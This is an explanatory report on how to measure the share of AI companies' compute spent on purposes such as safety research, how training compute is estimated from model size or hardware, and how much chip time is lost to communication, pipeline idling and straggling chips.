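# Measuring how much AI compute is spent on a stated purpose

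## What does it mean to say that a share of compute went to a task?

Compute is the processing power used for tasks such as training an artificial intelligence (AI) model. The companies that build the most advanced models have a limited amount of it, which they divide among uses such as running experiments, training new models, studying how to keep models safe and answering paying customers' requests. A compute share is the percentage of a company's compute that went to one such use. In 2023, OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had then secured to safety work, and in September 2026, Anthropic reported that safety made up about 6% of its AI research compute in a sample week, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*.

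The raw records for such figures probably exist. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, expect frontier developers to track compute meticulously, because they must control its cost and book hardware months ahead for large training runs. They think sorting the uses into categories is harder, and companies have no common convention for it. CSET, a research centre on security and technology at Georgetown University, pointed out that investors can compare companies' accounts because firms follow Generally Accepted Accounting Principles, but nobody has established a similar standard for compute. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that Anthropic named the lack of a standard method as a difficulty when it published its figures.

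### Chips, operations and hours

AI companies do this work on AI chips, processors that carry out many simple calculations at once. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the best known; others include Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) and Amazon's Trainium. The basic step is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. Strictly speaking, compute is the number of these operations. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) defines training compute as the total number of operations a computer needs to perform to train a model.

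Every chip has a peak rate, the most FLOP per second its maker says it can perform. The rate depends on numerical precision, the number of bits the chip uses for each number, so a peak rate given without its precision can be ambiguous by a factor of two. *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), from Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks trends in AI, lists Nvidia's H100 chip at 1,979 teraFLOP (trillion operations) per second with 8-bit numbers. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* uses half that rate, 989 teraFLOP per second with 16-bit numbers, for the H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market.

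Real jobs run well below the chips' peak rate because chips are idle much of the time while they wait for data or for one another. Utilisation is roughly the fraction of the peak rate that a job achieves in useful calculation. When Epoch AI estimated the training costs of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, it assumed utilisation of 15–35% for the main phase of training and 5–20% for reinforcement learning, a later phase.

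A chip-hour is one chip set aside for one hour, whether or not it calculates anything. If a team holds 1,000 chips for a day and a software fault leaves them idle all day, the team has used 24,000 chip-hours and performed almost no FLOP. Hours on different types of chip also need converting to a common unit before they can be added. Epoch AI does this by comparing peak 8-bit rates, so an hour on Amazon's Trainium2 counts as about 0.66 hours on an H100, and an hour on Nvidia's newer GB200 counts as 2.53.

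### From experiment to customer

Researchers begin work on a model by training small models, or large ones briefly, to find out which designs and data are worth using at full scale. In pretraining, the model then learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. In post-training, developers make the model usable by training it further, on worked examples and increasingly through reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers to problems, a program or another model scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Along the way, developers also run evaluations, which test what the model can do and how it behaves.

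The final training run produces the version of a model that a company releases. Epoch AI separates it from the experimental "derisking runs" that prepare for it. This matters because final runs account for only a minority of what developers spend on research compute, and most of that spending goes to work that customers never use directly.

After release, the company runs the finished model to answer requests, which engineers call inference. Compute is usually divided into compute for serving customers and research compute (many sources write "R&D compute"), which covers everything a company uses to research and train models.

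AI development also uses inference. Reinforcement learning consists largely of inference, since the model must write out its attempts before they can be scored, and researchers use models as coding assistants. Chan and colleagues therefore list internal inference separately from external deployment, alongside pre-, mid- and post-training, evaluation and experimentation. Compute that serves customers can also produce training data for a company's next model. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), which proposes a public ledger of company compute, separates out the portion of customer traffic that developers later use this way.

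### One week on 10,000 chips

Written out, the thing to measure is a simple fraction:

compute share = compute charged to the purpose ÷ base

Calculating a share of compute requires choosing a unit, a base, a period, a definition of the purpose, and an attribution rule. The base is the total that the share is a fraction of, and the attribution rule determines how a company assigns shared work and overhead to particular purposes.

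A hypothetical company shows the effect of these choices. It has 10,000 identical chips, which gives it 1.68 million chip-hours to account for in a 168-hour week. It divides its experiments into capability experiments, meant to make models able to do more, and safety experiments, meant to make them less likely to cause harm.

| Use | Chip-hours | Part of all chip-hours | Utilisation | Chip-hours × utilisation |
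|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 672,000 | 40% | – | – |
| Final training run | 504,000 | 30% | 40% | 201,600 |
| Capability experiments | 252,000 | 15% | 20% | 50,400 |
| Safety experiments | 84,000 | 5% | 20% | 16,800 |
| Idle or failed | 168,000 | 10% | – | – |

Safety experiments took 84,000 chip-hours. This is 5% of all chip-hours, 10% of the 840,000 research chip-hours (the final run and both sets of experiments), and 25% of the 336,000 chip-hours spent on experiments. All three percentages are correct, and a press office could report any of them as the "share of compute spent on safety".

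Measuring in FLOP instead of chip-hours changes the number again, lowering safety's share of research compute from 10% to 6.25%. Converting chip-hours to FLOP means multiplying by the utilisation and the peak rate. The peak rate is the same on every line here, so it cancels out of the fraction, leaving 16,800 out of 268,800 for safety. The share falls only because the final run does twice as much calculation per chip-hour as the experiments. Its utilisation of 40% is somewhat high compared with Epoch AI's assumptions, but a gap of this kind between one long, carefully tuned run and many small, hasty ones is plausible.

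The better unit depends on the question. Chip-hours are the natural unit for judging a company's commitment, because they record what it gave up when another team could have used the same chips. FLOP are closer to what went into a model, but equal amounts can have different effects. According to Epoch AI, a small amount of reasoning training lifted OpenAI's o1 far above the earlier GPT-4o on science and mathematics tests, while using the same compute for more pretraining would have brought negligible gains.

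The share could also be measured in money or energy. Epoch AI's central estimate is that Anthropic paid $1.95 per H100-equivalent hour in 2024. At that price, the week of safety experiments would cost about $164,000. If every chip costs the same, the share in money equals the share in chip-hours. The safety team's share would be lower in money than in chip-hours if the company gave it the older, cheaper machines. Energy matters mainly because some companies describe their capacity in units of power. OpenAI, for example, put its total at 1.9 gigawatts for the end of 2025. An energy share would give idle time less weight than a chip-hour share does, because chips draw less power when idle.

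The share also depends on which hours and whose chips the base includes. Excluding idle and failed hours raises the 5% to 5.6%. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run OpenAI's or Anthropic's models for their own customers, and Epoch AI estimates that including this capacity or not may change its figures for the two developers by around 10–25%. If partners of the invented company ran its models for another 336,000 chip-hours, and those hours were counted, its safety share of all compute would fall from 5% to about 4.2% even though nothing had changed in its laboratories. Its safety share of research compute would stay at 10%, which is one argument for using research compute as the base.

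The choice of period can mislead even more. Suppose the final run ends on Sunday night and the company hands those chips over to customers on Monday. In the following week, safety experiments still use 84,000 chip-hours, but their share of research chip-hours rises from 10% to 25%. One week's share is therefore a poor guide to the year's unless one knows what else was running. Long periods are also difficult to interpret, because the research behind a model comes months before its release. When Epoch AI compared spending with finished models, it matched each spending period to models released one quarter later.

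The ledger also assigns none of the final run to safety. This is disputable because the run is joint compute, meaning compute that serves several purposes. The sales department needs the resulting model, and so do the safety researchers who will study it. If the company split the final run in the same proportion as its experiments, a quarter of it, or 126,000 chip-hours, would go to safety. The safety total would then be 210,000 chip-hours, which is 25% of research chip-hours and 12.5% of all chip-hours. The idle hours raise the same problem, since they could be assigned to the teams whose jobs failed or to no one.

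The share also depends on how safety is defined. Dean and Larsen count any work that improves capabilities as capabilities compute, even if it also benefits safety. Under this strict definition, if half of the invented company's safety experiments also improved capabilities, only 42,000 chip-hours would count as safety compute, or 5% of research chip-hours. A broader definition could include the classifiers that screen customers' requests for misuse. In Dean and Larsen's example, those classifiers take 4% of all compute, and research without notable capability effects (a category wider than safety) takes another 4%. Counting the screening as safety work would therefore raise the maximum share that the company in that example could report from 4% to 8%.

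### Why people want the number

The most obvious reason is that a pledge to spend some percentage of compute on safety means little if outsiders can't later tell whether the company kept it. They can tell only if the pledge and the later report are based on the same five choices. A company that promises a share of all compute but reports a share of experiments can appear to have kept its pledge when it hasn't.

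People also want to know whether safety work keeps pace with capability work. Chan and colleagues worry that as AI systems take over more of AI research, capabilities may speed up more than safety does, partly because safety is harder to measure. A falling safety share would be a warning sign, but the share only measures effort, and does so imperfectly. Business Today reports Anthropic's caveat that some safety research depends more on human expertise than on computing power. A laboratory could do excellent safety work on few chips, or use a large share of its compute on safety experiments that teach little. To compare progress, Chan and colleagues rely on other measures, such as AI systems' performance on safety research tasks relative to capability research tasks, and surveys of staff in different teams.

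The newest use is monitoring a slowdown. Transformer's *The AI slowdown is coming* reported that in the summer of 2026 more than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists compute allocation among three things the public should be able to see while the world considers such pacing. IFP, a Washington think tank, proposes defining pacing in terms of allocation. Once automated AI research crosses a risk threshold, companies would get incentives to move compute and talent towards serving users, building applications or making further research safer.

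Dean and Larsen propose that companies publish their compute allocation, perhaps every two weeks, and that an outside auditor verify it. In their illustration, pacing reduces capabilities research from 66% of compute to 20%, while serving customers rises to 51%. The share spent on capabilities research is the most important number under such a scheme, and companies would have a motive to relabel their work, so the definition has to be hard to evade. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would rather count harmless work as capabilities research than miss real capabilities research.

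A safety share alone would not be enough for this purpose, because it can rise without any slowdown. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that can take compute for extra safety research either from serving customers or from capability research. Only the second choice delays new capabilities. The hypothetical company could double its safety experiments to 168,000 chip-hours either way, which would bring safety to 10% of all chip-hours. Safety's share of research chip-hours would differ only a little, at about 18% if the compute came from serving customers and 20% if it came from capability experiments, but in the second case the company would have cut its capability experiments by a third.

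## How is the compute of one training run calculated?

The final training run took 504,000 of the invented company's 840,000 research chip-hours, so a mistake in counting its compute shifts any share stated in FLOP. One standard method calculates the run's compute from the model's size and the amount of text it trains on, and the other uses the number of chips and how long they ran.

### Counting from the model

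A language model consists mostly of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) estimates how much arithmetic each token takes.

To process a token, the chip multiplies each parameter by an incoming number and adds the product to a running total. That makes one multiplication and one addition, so this "forward pass" costs about 2 FLOP per parameter. Training then needs a "backward pass", which traces the model's prediction error back through its layers. At each layer the chip does two calculations about as large as the forward one. The first finds how the error depends on the layer's inputs, which lets the chip continue to the layer before. The second finds how the error depends on the parameters, which tells the training program how to adjust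 them. The backward pass therefore costs about 4 FLOP per parameter, and the two passes together cost 6. For a model with N parameters and D training tokens, the total compute C is

C ≈ 6ND

A model with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. If the developer trains on the same text twice, its tokens count twice in D, the number of training tokens.

People disagree about which parameters belong in N. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) explains that Kaplan and colleagues left out the embeddings, the tables that turn tokens into numbers, whereas DeepMind's 2022 "Chinchilla" study counted every parameter. The choice matters more for small models, because the tables make up a much larger share of their parameters. For the original Transformer of 2017, which had about 210 million parameters, Epoch AI's *Estimation* adds up the arithmetic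 layer by layer and gets 7.0 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Using 6ND with all the parameters gives about 9.5 × 10¹⁸, over a third more, largely because 62 million of them are in embedding tables, and looking up a table entry takes no arithmetic.

The formula also leaves out attention, the part of the model that relates each token to the others in its context (the text the model handles at once). These comparisons use no parameters, and their number grows with the length of the context. In Kaplan and colleagues' formula, attention adds 2 × layers × context length × width to the forward pass, where width is how many numbers represent each token inside the model. In a model of standard proportions, the ratio of this addition to the parameter arithmetic is context length / (12 × width). *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (Korthikanti, Casper and colleagues, 2022) lists a width of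 12,288 and a context of 2,048 tokens for OpenAI's GPT-3, so attention added about 1.4%. With a context of 131,072 tokens, the same model would need almost 90% more arithmetic than 6ND suggests.

Even the size of the attention term depends on whether a formula counts unnecessary comparisons. A token in a language model attends only to earlier tokens, so about half of the full grid of comparisons isn't needed. Google's 2022 paper on its PaLM model uses a formula, reproduced in *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023), whose attention term is twice as large as Kaplan and colleagues' once theirs is tripled to cover both passes. Developers can also stop attention from crossing between unrelated documents that share a context. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that attention took only about 2% of the arithmetic in one pretraining run with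 this restriction.

A larger correction applies to mixture-of-experts models. These contain many parallel blocks of parameters, called experts, and a small router sends each token through only a few of them. N should then count only the active parameters, those that each token passes through. DeepSeek-V3, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. Putting 671 billion into the formula would overstate its compute by a factor of 18. Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, put its training compute at about 250 billion FLOP per token. They give 2,448 billion for Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama model, which is smaller in total but uses all its parameters for every token.

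### Counting from the hardware

The second method needs no knowledge of the model:

C ≈ chips × seconds × peak rate × utilisation

Epoch AI's worked example is ImageGPT, an image model from OpenAI. OpenAI said that training one version, iGPT-L, took the equivalent of roughly 2,500 days on a single V100, an older Nvidia chip with a peak 16-bit speed of 125 trillion FLOP per second. Multiplying that time by the peak speed and an assumed utilisation of 30% gives 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

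The weak point is the utilisation, which outsiders usually have to guess. For this reason Epoch AI prefers to count from the model when it has enough detail. It puts typical utilisation for large training runs at 30–50%, but some recent runs fall well below this. *Beam Model Technical Report* gives 21% while pretraining ran steadily on Nvidia's B300 chips, 18% once the slow warm-up after restarts is included, and 13.7% in a later phase with longer contexts. Anyone who assumed 40% for that pretraining run would have overestimated its compute more than twofold. (The next section explains where the rest of the chips' capacity goes.)

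The usual measure of utilisation is model FLOP utilisation (MFU), which comes from the PaLM paper. A developer measures how many tokens the run processes per second, multiplies that by the FLOP the model mathematically requires per token, and divides by the combined peak rate of all the chips. The two methods are therefore not fully independent, because MFU depends on a count of the model's FLOP per token. If a developer leaves attention out of that count, its MFU will be lower, and a hardware-based estimate that uses that MFU will leave attention out too.

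MFU also excludes repeated arithmetic. The backward pass needs the forward pass's intermediate results, called activations, which may not fit in the chips' memory for a large model. Developers can discard most of them and recompute them when needed. Doing so for the whole model requires a second forward pass, which raises the compute from 6 to about 8 FLOP per parameter per token. Hardware FLOP utilisation includes this repeated work.

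Korthikanti and colleagues at Nvidia found that full recomputation made training take 30–40% longer. They developed a method that recomputes only the activations that take up a lot of memory but need little arithmetic to recompute. For a 530-billion-parameter model trained on 2,240 chips, this raised MFU from 42.1% to 54.2%. Full recomputation performs about 8 operations for every 6 that MFU counts, so hardware utilisation in the slower version must have been about 56%. The chips were therefore about as busy in both versions, but about a quarter of their work in the slower one was repetition.

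The choice between MFU and hardware utilisation depends on the purpose of the count. MFU gives the compute that went into the model, while hardware utilisation gives the compute that the chips performed. Confusing them can change a total by a third. If a company used one measure for its final run and the other for its safety experiments, the error would distort its compute share.

### DeepSeek-V3 counted both ways

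DeepSeek published enough about V3 to try both methods. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 37 billion active parameters, 14.8 trillion pretraining tokens and 2.664 million chip-hours of pretraining on Nvidia's H800. Counting from the model gives

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The chip-hours equal 9.59 billion chip-seconds, so each chip averaged about 343 trillion FLOP per second. This is 35% of the H800's 16-bit peak of 989 trillion, well within Epoch AI's typical range.

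DeepSeek's own figures are higher. Zhao and colleagues, who worked at the company, report an MFU of 38.9% when they count only attention to earlier tokens, and 43.7% when they count the full grid. At the 272.8 billion tokens a day they report for the cluster of 2,048 chips, the difference is about 31 billion FLOP per token. Attention to earlier tokens takes half the compute of the full grid, so it also accounts for about 31 billion of the 250 billion FLOP per token that they give for V3. That leaves 219 billion for the parameters, close to the estimate of 6 × 37 billion, or 222 billion.

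| FLOP counted per token | Pretraining total | Part of 16-bit peak | Part of 8-bit peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 222 billion (6 × active parameters) | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 35% | 17% |
| 250 billion (with attention to earlier tokens) | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 39% | 19% |
| 281 billion (with the full attention grid) | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 44% | 22% |

All three rows describe the same run on the same chips. The last column is included because DeepSeek did most of its matrix multiplications with 8-bit numbers, for which the chip's peak is twice as high. The H800 differs from the H100 mainly in its slower links between chips and weaker 64-bit arithmetic, so the H100's 8-bit peak of 1,979 trillion operations per second should apply. Neither peak is quite right, because DeepSeek kept attention, the output layer and some other parts at higher precision.

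Papers also differ on which peak they use to calculate MFU. Zhao and colleagues divide by the 16-bit peak, as does *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for AI infrastructure. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) uses the peak for whichever precision the run uses. An MFU is therefore of little use for counting compute unless the precision of its peak is known. For example, multiplying DeepSeek's 39% by the 8-bit peak would give 7.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, twice the correct figure.

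Numerical precision can distort a compute share even when the FLOP are counted correctly, because FLOP counts generally give an 8-bit operation the same weight as a 16-bit one. Suppose two teams each use 1,000 chips for a day at half of peak, one with 8-bit numbers and the other with 16-bit. If the chips' peak is twice as high for 8-bit operations, the first team performs two-thirds of the total FLOP, although each team used half of the chip-hours.

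DeepSeek reports that each trillion tokens took 180,000 chip-hours. Multiplying that rate by the 14.8 trillion training tokens gives exactly the reported total of 2.664 million chip-hours. DeepSeek may therefore have calculated the total from a typical rate instead of adding up hours from the cluster's logs. If so, the total would leave out hours lost to interruptions, though DeepSeek says the run was remarkably stable and never had to go back to an earlier point.

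After pretraining, DeepSeek used another 119,000 chip-hours to teach the model to handle longer contexts and 5,000 for post-training. This brings the total to 2.788 million chip-hours, which excludes DeepSeek's earlier research and its experiments on architectures, algorithms and data.

### How large the errors can be

Epoch AI grades each estimate as "confident", "likely" or "speculative" depending on how much it had to assume, whichever method it used. It intends the true value to lie within a factor of 3, 10 or about 31 of the estimate, respectively, with 90% probability. An estimate is confident if it follows from published details without further assumptions, or if only the utilisation is missing, because the plausible range for utilisation is fairly narrow. The estimate for MedBERT, a medical language model, is graded likely. Its developers trained it for a week on one chip but didn't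 state the precision or whether they used the chip's specialised matrix units, which could change the estimate fourfold. The estimate for GPT-4 is speculative because Epoch AI had to infer the chips and training time from second-hand reports.

When developers publish too little information for either method, Epoch AI sometimes estimates a model's training compute by comparing its test scores with those of models whose compute is known. It did this for 11 models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and called the results more speculative than most of its estimates.

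Even a threefold error in estimating a run's compute can greatly change a compute share. In the invented company, safety experiments made up 6.25% of research FLOP. That share would appear to be 2.5% if an outsider overestimated only the final run's compute by a factor of three, or 12.5% if they underestimated it by the same factor. The company should be much more accurate because it can read the tokens and chip-hours from its own records. Its main difficulty is deciding which work belongs to the run.

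### What 6ND misses in newer runs

This has become harder as developers rely more on reinforcement learning, because the count must then include the answers the model writes. Writing a token takes only a forward pass, or about 2 FLOP per parameter, while training on it takes the usual 6. As a first approximation,

C ≈ 2N × tokens generated + 6N × tokens trained on

If the developer trains once on everything the model generates, generation accounts for a quarter of the FLOP. But developers may discard many answers, for example because every attempt at a problem failed and there is little to learn from them. Generation accounts for more than half of the FLOP once the model generates more than three tokens for each one used in training. If a second model scores the answers, its forward passes add more compute, and long answers also increase the compute needed for attention.

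For example, a model with 100 billion active parameters that generates 1 trillion tokens and trains on a quarter of them uses 2 × 10²³ FLOP for generation and 1.5 × 10²³ for training, so generation makes up 57% of the total. Generation's share of chip-hours is probably larger, because a model generates its answer one token at a time. Zhao and colleagues explain that this leaves the chip limited by how fast it can read its memory, and they call the speed of generation a critical bottleneck in reinforcement learning. If, for illustration, generation ran at 10% utilisation and training at 30%, generation would take 80% of the chip-hours.

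An outsider can't calculate the compute used for reinforcement learning from the model's size and pretraining data, because neither shows how much text the model generated during that stage. They can calculate it from the hardware only if the developer discloses the chip-hours used for reinforcement learning and a utilisation figure that covers both generating text and updating the model.

Synthetic data, meaning training text generated by a model, raises a similar problem. Generating a token with a model that has M active parameters takes about 2M FLOP, while training a model with N active parameters on that token once takes 6N. Generating the text therefore takes more compute than training on it once if the generating model has more than three times as many active parameters as the model being trained. The threshold is lower if the developer discards much of the generated text. The 6ND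 formula counts only the training compute, so it gives the same figure whether a person or a model wrote the text.

In distillation, a developer trains one model to imitate another, usually more capable one. DeepSeek did this in V3's post-training, using a model from its R1 series as the teacher. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) objects that DeepSeek's figure of under $6 million for V3 leaves out the cost of developing R1, and calls this accounting "myopic". The paper argues that developers should count all the compute used on a project, including compute for teacher models, data creation and abandoned versions. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, recommends counting only end-to-end training and leaving out recomputation and discarded branches, which the paper regards as a loophole.

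Their objection is a good one for V3 as a whole, but it hardly affects the figure of 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for pretraining, since the distillation came afterwards. It undermines the figure of 5,000 chip-hours for post-training, which is so low partly because another model had already been trained to reason. Leaving the teacher out of the student's total matters less for a company's overall compute share, because the teacher's chip-hours stay in the company's base whichever model the company assigns them to.

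## How much chip time is lost to communication, synchronisation and uneven load?

The invented company's final run worked at 40% of its chips' peak rate. Part of the shortfall occurs while the chips are busy, because they also have to read their memory and do calculations that don't suit their fastest units. The rest is time the chips spend waiting for data or for other chips, which adds to a job's chip-hours but not to its FLOP.

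Training consists of many repeated steps. In each step, the chips run a batch of text through the model forwards and backwards, combine their results and update the parameters once. *DMuon-2* (2026), a paper on methods for the update, times each part of a step for one model on 16 chips. Two of its set-ups compare as follows, in milliseconds:

| Part of the step | First set-up | Second set-up |
|---|---|---|
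| Forward pass | 139.7 | 128.2 |
| Backward pass | 285.5 | 260.0 |
| Parameter update | 6.5 | 296.7 |
| Exposed communication | 14.4 | 207.7 |
| Idle or waiting | 12.7 | 60.7 |
| Whole step | 458.8 | 953.3 |

Exposed communication is time when a chip exchanges data without calculating anything. Together with idling, it takes up 6% of the step in the first set-up and 28% in the second. The forward and backward passes take about the same time in both, so counting the model's FLOP would show almost no difference between two jobs, even though one needs twice the chip-hours.

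### Four ways to divide a model

Developers use many chips partly for speed and partly because a large model doesn't fit on one. NVIDIA's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) estimates that training Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama model takes about 12,900 gigabytes of memory, about 160 times what an 80-gigabyte chip holds. Developers can spread the work in four main ways, and large runs combine several.

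In data parallelism, each chip or group of chips holds a full copy of the model and processes different text. Each copy produces its own gradients, the numbers used to adjust each parameter. The chips must average these gradients before updating the model, so the other copies wait for the slowest.

Tensor parallelism splits the calculation inside each layer across chips. Each chip computes part of the layer's result, and the chips must combine these parts before they can continue. They do this several times per layer, in both the forward and backward passes.

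In pipeline parallelism, each chip or group of chips holds a few consecutive layers, called a stage, and passes its results to the next stage. The stages exchange little data, but the later ones are idle until the first results reach them.

Expert parallelism spreads the experts in a mixture-of-experts model across different chips. Once the router has chosen the experts for each token, the token's data is sent to the chips that hold those experts, and the results are later sent back. Engineers call this exchange an all-to-all because any chip may need to send data to any other.

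Tensor parallelism moves far more data between chips than pipeline parallelism does. According to *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues, 2021), tensor-parallel traffic is 8bsh(t−1)/t numbers per layer for each chip, where b is the number of sequences processed together, s their length in tokens, h the model's width and t the number of chips sharing the layer. For one sequence of 2,048 tokens, GPT-3's width of 12,288 and eight chips, that is 176 million numbers, or 352 megabytes at two bytes each. A pipeline stage passes on only bsh numbers, about 50 megabytes, once in each direction. Developers therefore usually keep tensor parallelism within a server, where links are roughly ten times as fast as those between servers, and run the pipeline across servers. Narayanan and colleagues found that a poor combination of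 the two could halve a job's speed.

### What the exchanges cost

The usual way to average gradients is a ring all-reduce. The n chips form a ring, and each cuts its gradients into n pieces. In every round, each chip passes one piece to its neighbour, which adds its own numbers to it. After n−1 rounds, every chip holds the finished total of one piece, and another n−1 rounds carry the finished pieces to everyone. Each round moves 1/n of the data, so

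time ≈ 2(n−1)/n × data size / bandwidth

Suppose the gradients take up 14 gigabytes (7 billion parameters at two bytes each) and the link carries 50 gigabytes per second, NVIDIA's figure for one common type of connection between servers. The exchange takes 0.49 seconds with eight chips and 0.56 seconds with 1,000. The formula leaves out the short delay at the start of each message, which adds up in a very long ring.

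Only part of that time is lost. The backward pass produces the gradients of the model's last layers first, so the chips can start exchanging them while they calculate the rest. If a step has 2 seconds of calculation and 0.45 of the 0.56 seconds of communication overlaps with the calculation, the step takes 2.11 seconds. The 0.11 seconds that don't overlap, known as exposed communication, make up 5% of the step. Without any overlap, communication would make up 22%.

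*MegaScale* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) measured the gain from overlapping communication with computation in a training system at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. On 256 chips, overlapping the tensor-parallel exchanges raised MFU from 53.3% to 55.5%. Overlapping the pipeline exchanges as well raised it to 58.0%, and adding the data-parallel ones raised it to 59.5%. On 12,288 chips, the full system reached 55.2%, compared with 41.2% for the version of Megatron-LM used as the baseline.

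Using more chips for the same batch increases the share of chip time lost to communication, because each chip has less to calculate while the gradient exchange takes about as long as before. Jiang and colleagues kept the batch at 6,144 sequences and found that MFU fell from 59.1% on 3,072 chips to 55.2% on 12,288. A developer who adds chips to finish sooner therefore uses more chip-hours to train the same model.

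Mixture-of-experts models lose the most time to communication because each token passes through few parameters, which leaves little calculation to run during the exchanges. DeepSeek-V3 has 58 layers with experts, and each needs two all-to-all exchanges in the forward pass and two in the backward pass, for a total of 232. If each exchange moves 200 megabytes at 50 gigabytes per second, it takes 4 milliseconds, and all 232 take nearly a second.

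*MegaScale-MoE* (Jin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports that communication took 43.6% of the forward pass and 32% of total training time for one of ByteDance's internal models before the work was reorganised. For DeepSeek-V3, NVIDIA says that exchanging data between chips that hold different experts takes up to 60% of training time without optimisation and 30–40% with faster exchange software. Running these exchanges at the same time as calculation brought the part that still delays training below 5%. However, the exchange software occupies some of the chip's processing units, which makes matrix multiplication roughly 20% less efficient. Part of the communication loss therefore becomes slower calculation, which is harder to detect.

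Some developers avoid the data exchange between chips that expert parallelism requires. *INTELLECT-3* (2025) reports that the team left expert parallelism off because it made training slower with that run's settings.

*Analyzing Communication Predictability in LLM Training* (2025) found that communication took up to 20%, 27%, 43%, 53% and 55% of step time in five production jobs on 384 to 1,664 chips. The paper divides communication time by step time, which overstates the loss if some of the communication happened at the same time as calculation.

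### Idle time in the pipeline

To keep a pipeline busy, developers cut each batch into smaller portions called micro-batches, which follow one another through the stages. Early in the step the later stages are still waiting for the first micro-batch, and at the end the stages that have finished wait for the rest. With p stages of equal speed and m micro-batches, the step lasts as long as m+p−1 micro-batches take on one stage, and each stage works for m of them. The idle share is therefore

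(p−1) / (m+p−1)

With 16 stages (p) and 64 micro-batches (m), the idle share is 15/79, or 19% of all chip time. Narayanan and colleagues use (p−1)/m, which divides the idle time by the length of a step without idling and gives 23% for the same pipeline. That figure is correct as they define it, but it isn't the share of chip time lost.

Using more micro-batches reduces idle time. A pipeline with 16 stages would be idle for 48% of the step with 16 micro-batches, and for 6% with 256. But each batch contains a limited number of sequences, and very large batches can make training less effective. Interleaving also reduces idle time, by giving each chip several small groups of layers from different parts of the model instead of one large group. Four groups per chip cut the idle time to a quarter, or 5.5% of the step in the example, but quadruple the traffic between stages.

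In the largest test by Narayanan and colleagues, a trillion-parameter model ran on 3,072 chips. The chips held six copies of the model, each divided into 64 pipeline stages, with every layer split across eight chips. Each copy processed 512 sequences per step. With one sequence per micro-batch and no interleaving, the pipeline would have been idle for 11% of the step. The run reached 52% of peak when recomputation of the forward pass is counted, or about 39% as MFU, which excludes it.

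### Waiting for the slowest chip

These formulas assume that equal chips do equal work. When they don't, the chips that finish early wait for the last one. If nine of ten chips need 1.0 second for their part of a step and the tenth needs 1.2, the nine each wait 0.2 seconds. Together they waste 1.8 of the 12 chip-seconds the step takes, or 15%. In general,

share of time spent waiting = 1 − average time / slowest time

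Using more chips doesn't reduce the share of chip time lost to a slow chip, which engineers call a straggler. If one chip in 10,000 takes 1.2 seconds over a step that the others finish in 1 second, the loss rises to almost 17%, because the rest sit idle until it finishes.

How much time a developer can recover depends on why the chip finishes late. If the chip has too much work, sharing the work evenly shortens the step from 1.2 seconds to 1.02, while replacing a faulty chip shortens it to 1.0.

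Jiang and colleagues found that about 0.5% of machines were substantially slower than the others. A job on 1,500 machines picked at random would contain seven or eight of them. In one set of experiments, certain machines took about 10% longer than the rest to do the same forward calculations, and removing them raised MFU by about 0.7 percentage points. The gain would have been larger if the whole step had been delayed by 10%, but the forward pass is only part of the step, and some of the delay presumably overlapped with other waits.

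Chips can also run at different speeds without being faulty. *Lit Silicon* (2025) describes how uneven temperatures make some chips in a group run ahead of others. In its mixture-of-experts test, the chips had to synchronise at every layer, whereas in ordinary training they synchronised at the end of the step.

### The ByteDance study of 3,079 jobs

The best evidence on the size of these losses comes from *Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), which studied 3,079 pretraining jobs run on a ByteDance cluster between January and May 2024. Each job used at least 128 chips. For about a tenth of the training steps, ByteDance's software recorded when each forward calculation, backward calculation and data exchange began and ended.

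From these records, Lin and colleagues simulated how long each job would have taken without stragglers. They first gave all operations of the same type the same duration. For calculations they used the average, because most of the unevenness came from badly divided work, and dividing it evenly would bring each duration to the average. For data transfers they used the median, because a few faulty connections produced very long delays that would have distorted an average.

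The simulator then replayed the job in the original order. It started each operation as soon as the operations it depended on had finished, and started an exchange only when all participants were ready. The slowdown S is the simulated time of the job as it really ran (T) divided by the simulated time without stragglers (T_ideal). The share of chip-hours lost is 1 − 1/S, so a job that took 10% longer than it would have without stragglers lost 9% of its chip-hours.

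They checked the method by deliberately slowing down one chip. The measured slowdowns were 1.16, 1.40 and 2.03, and the simulator's estimates were 1.21, 1.42 and 1.98. These errors are small enough for an overall estimate, but too large to tell whether a particular job lost 3% or 6%.

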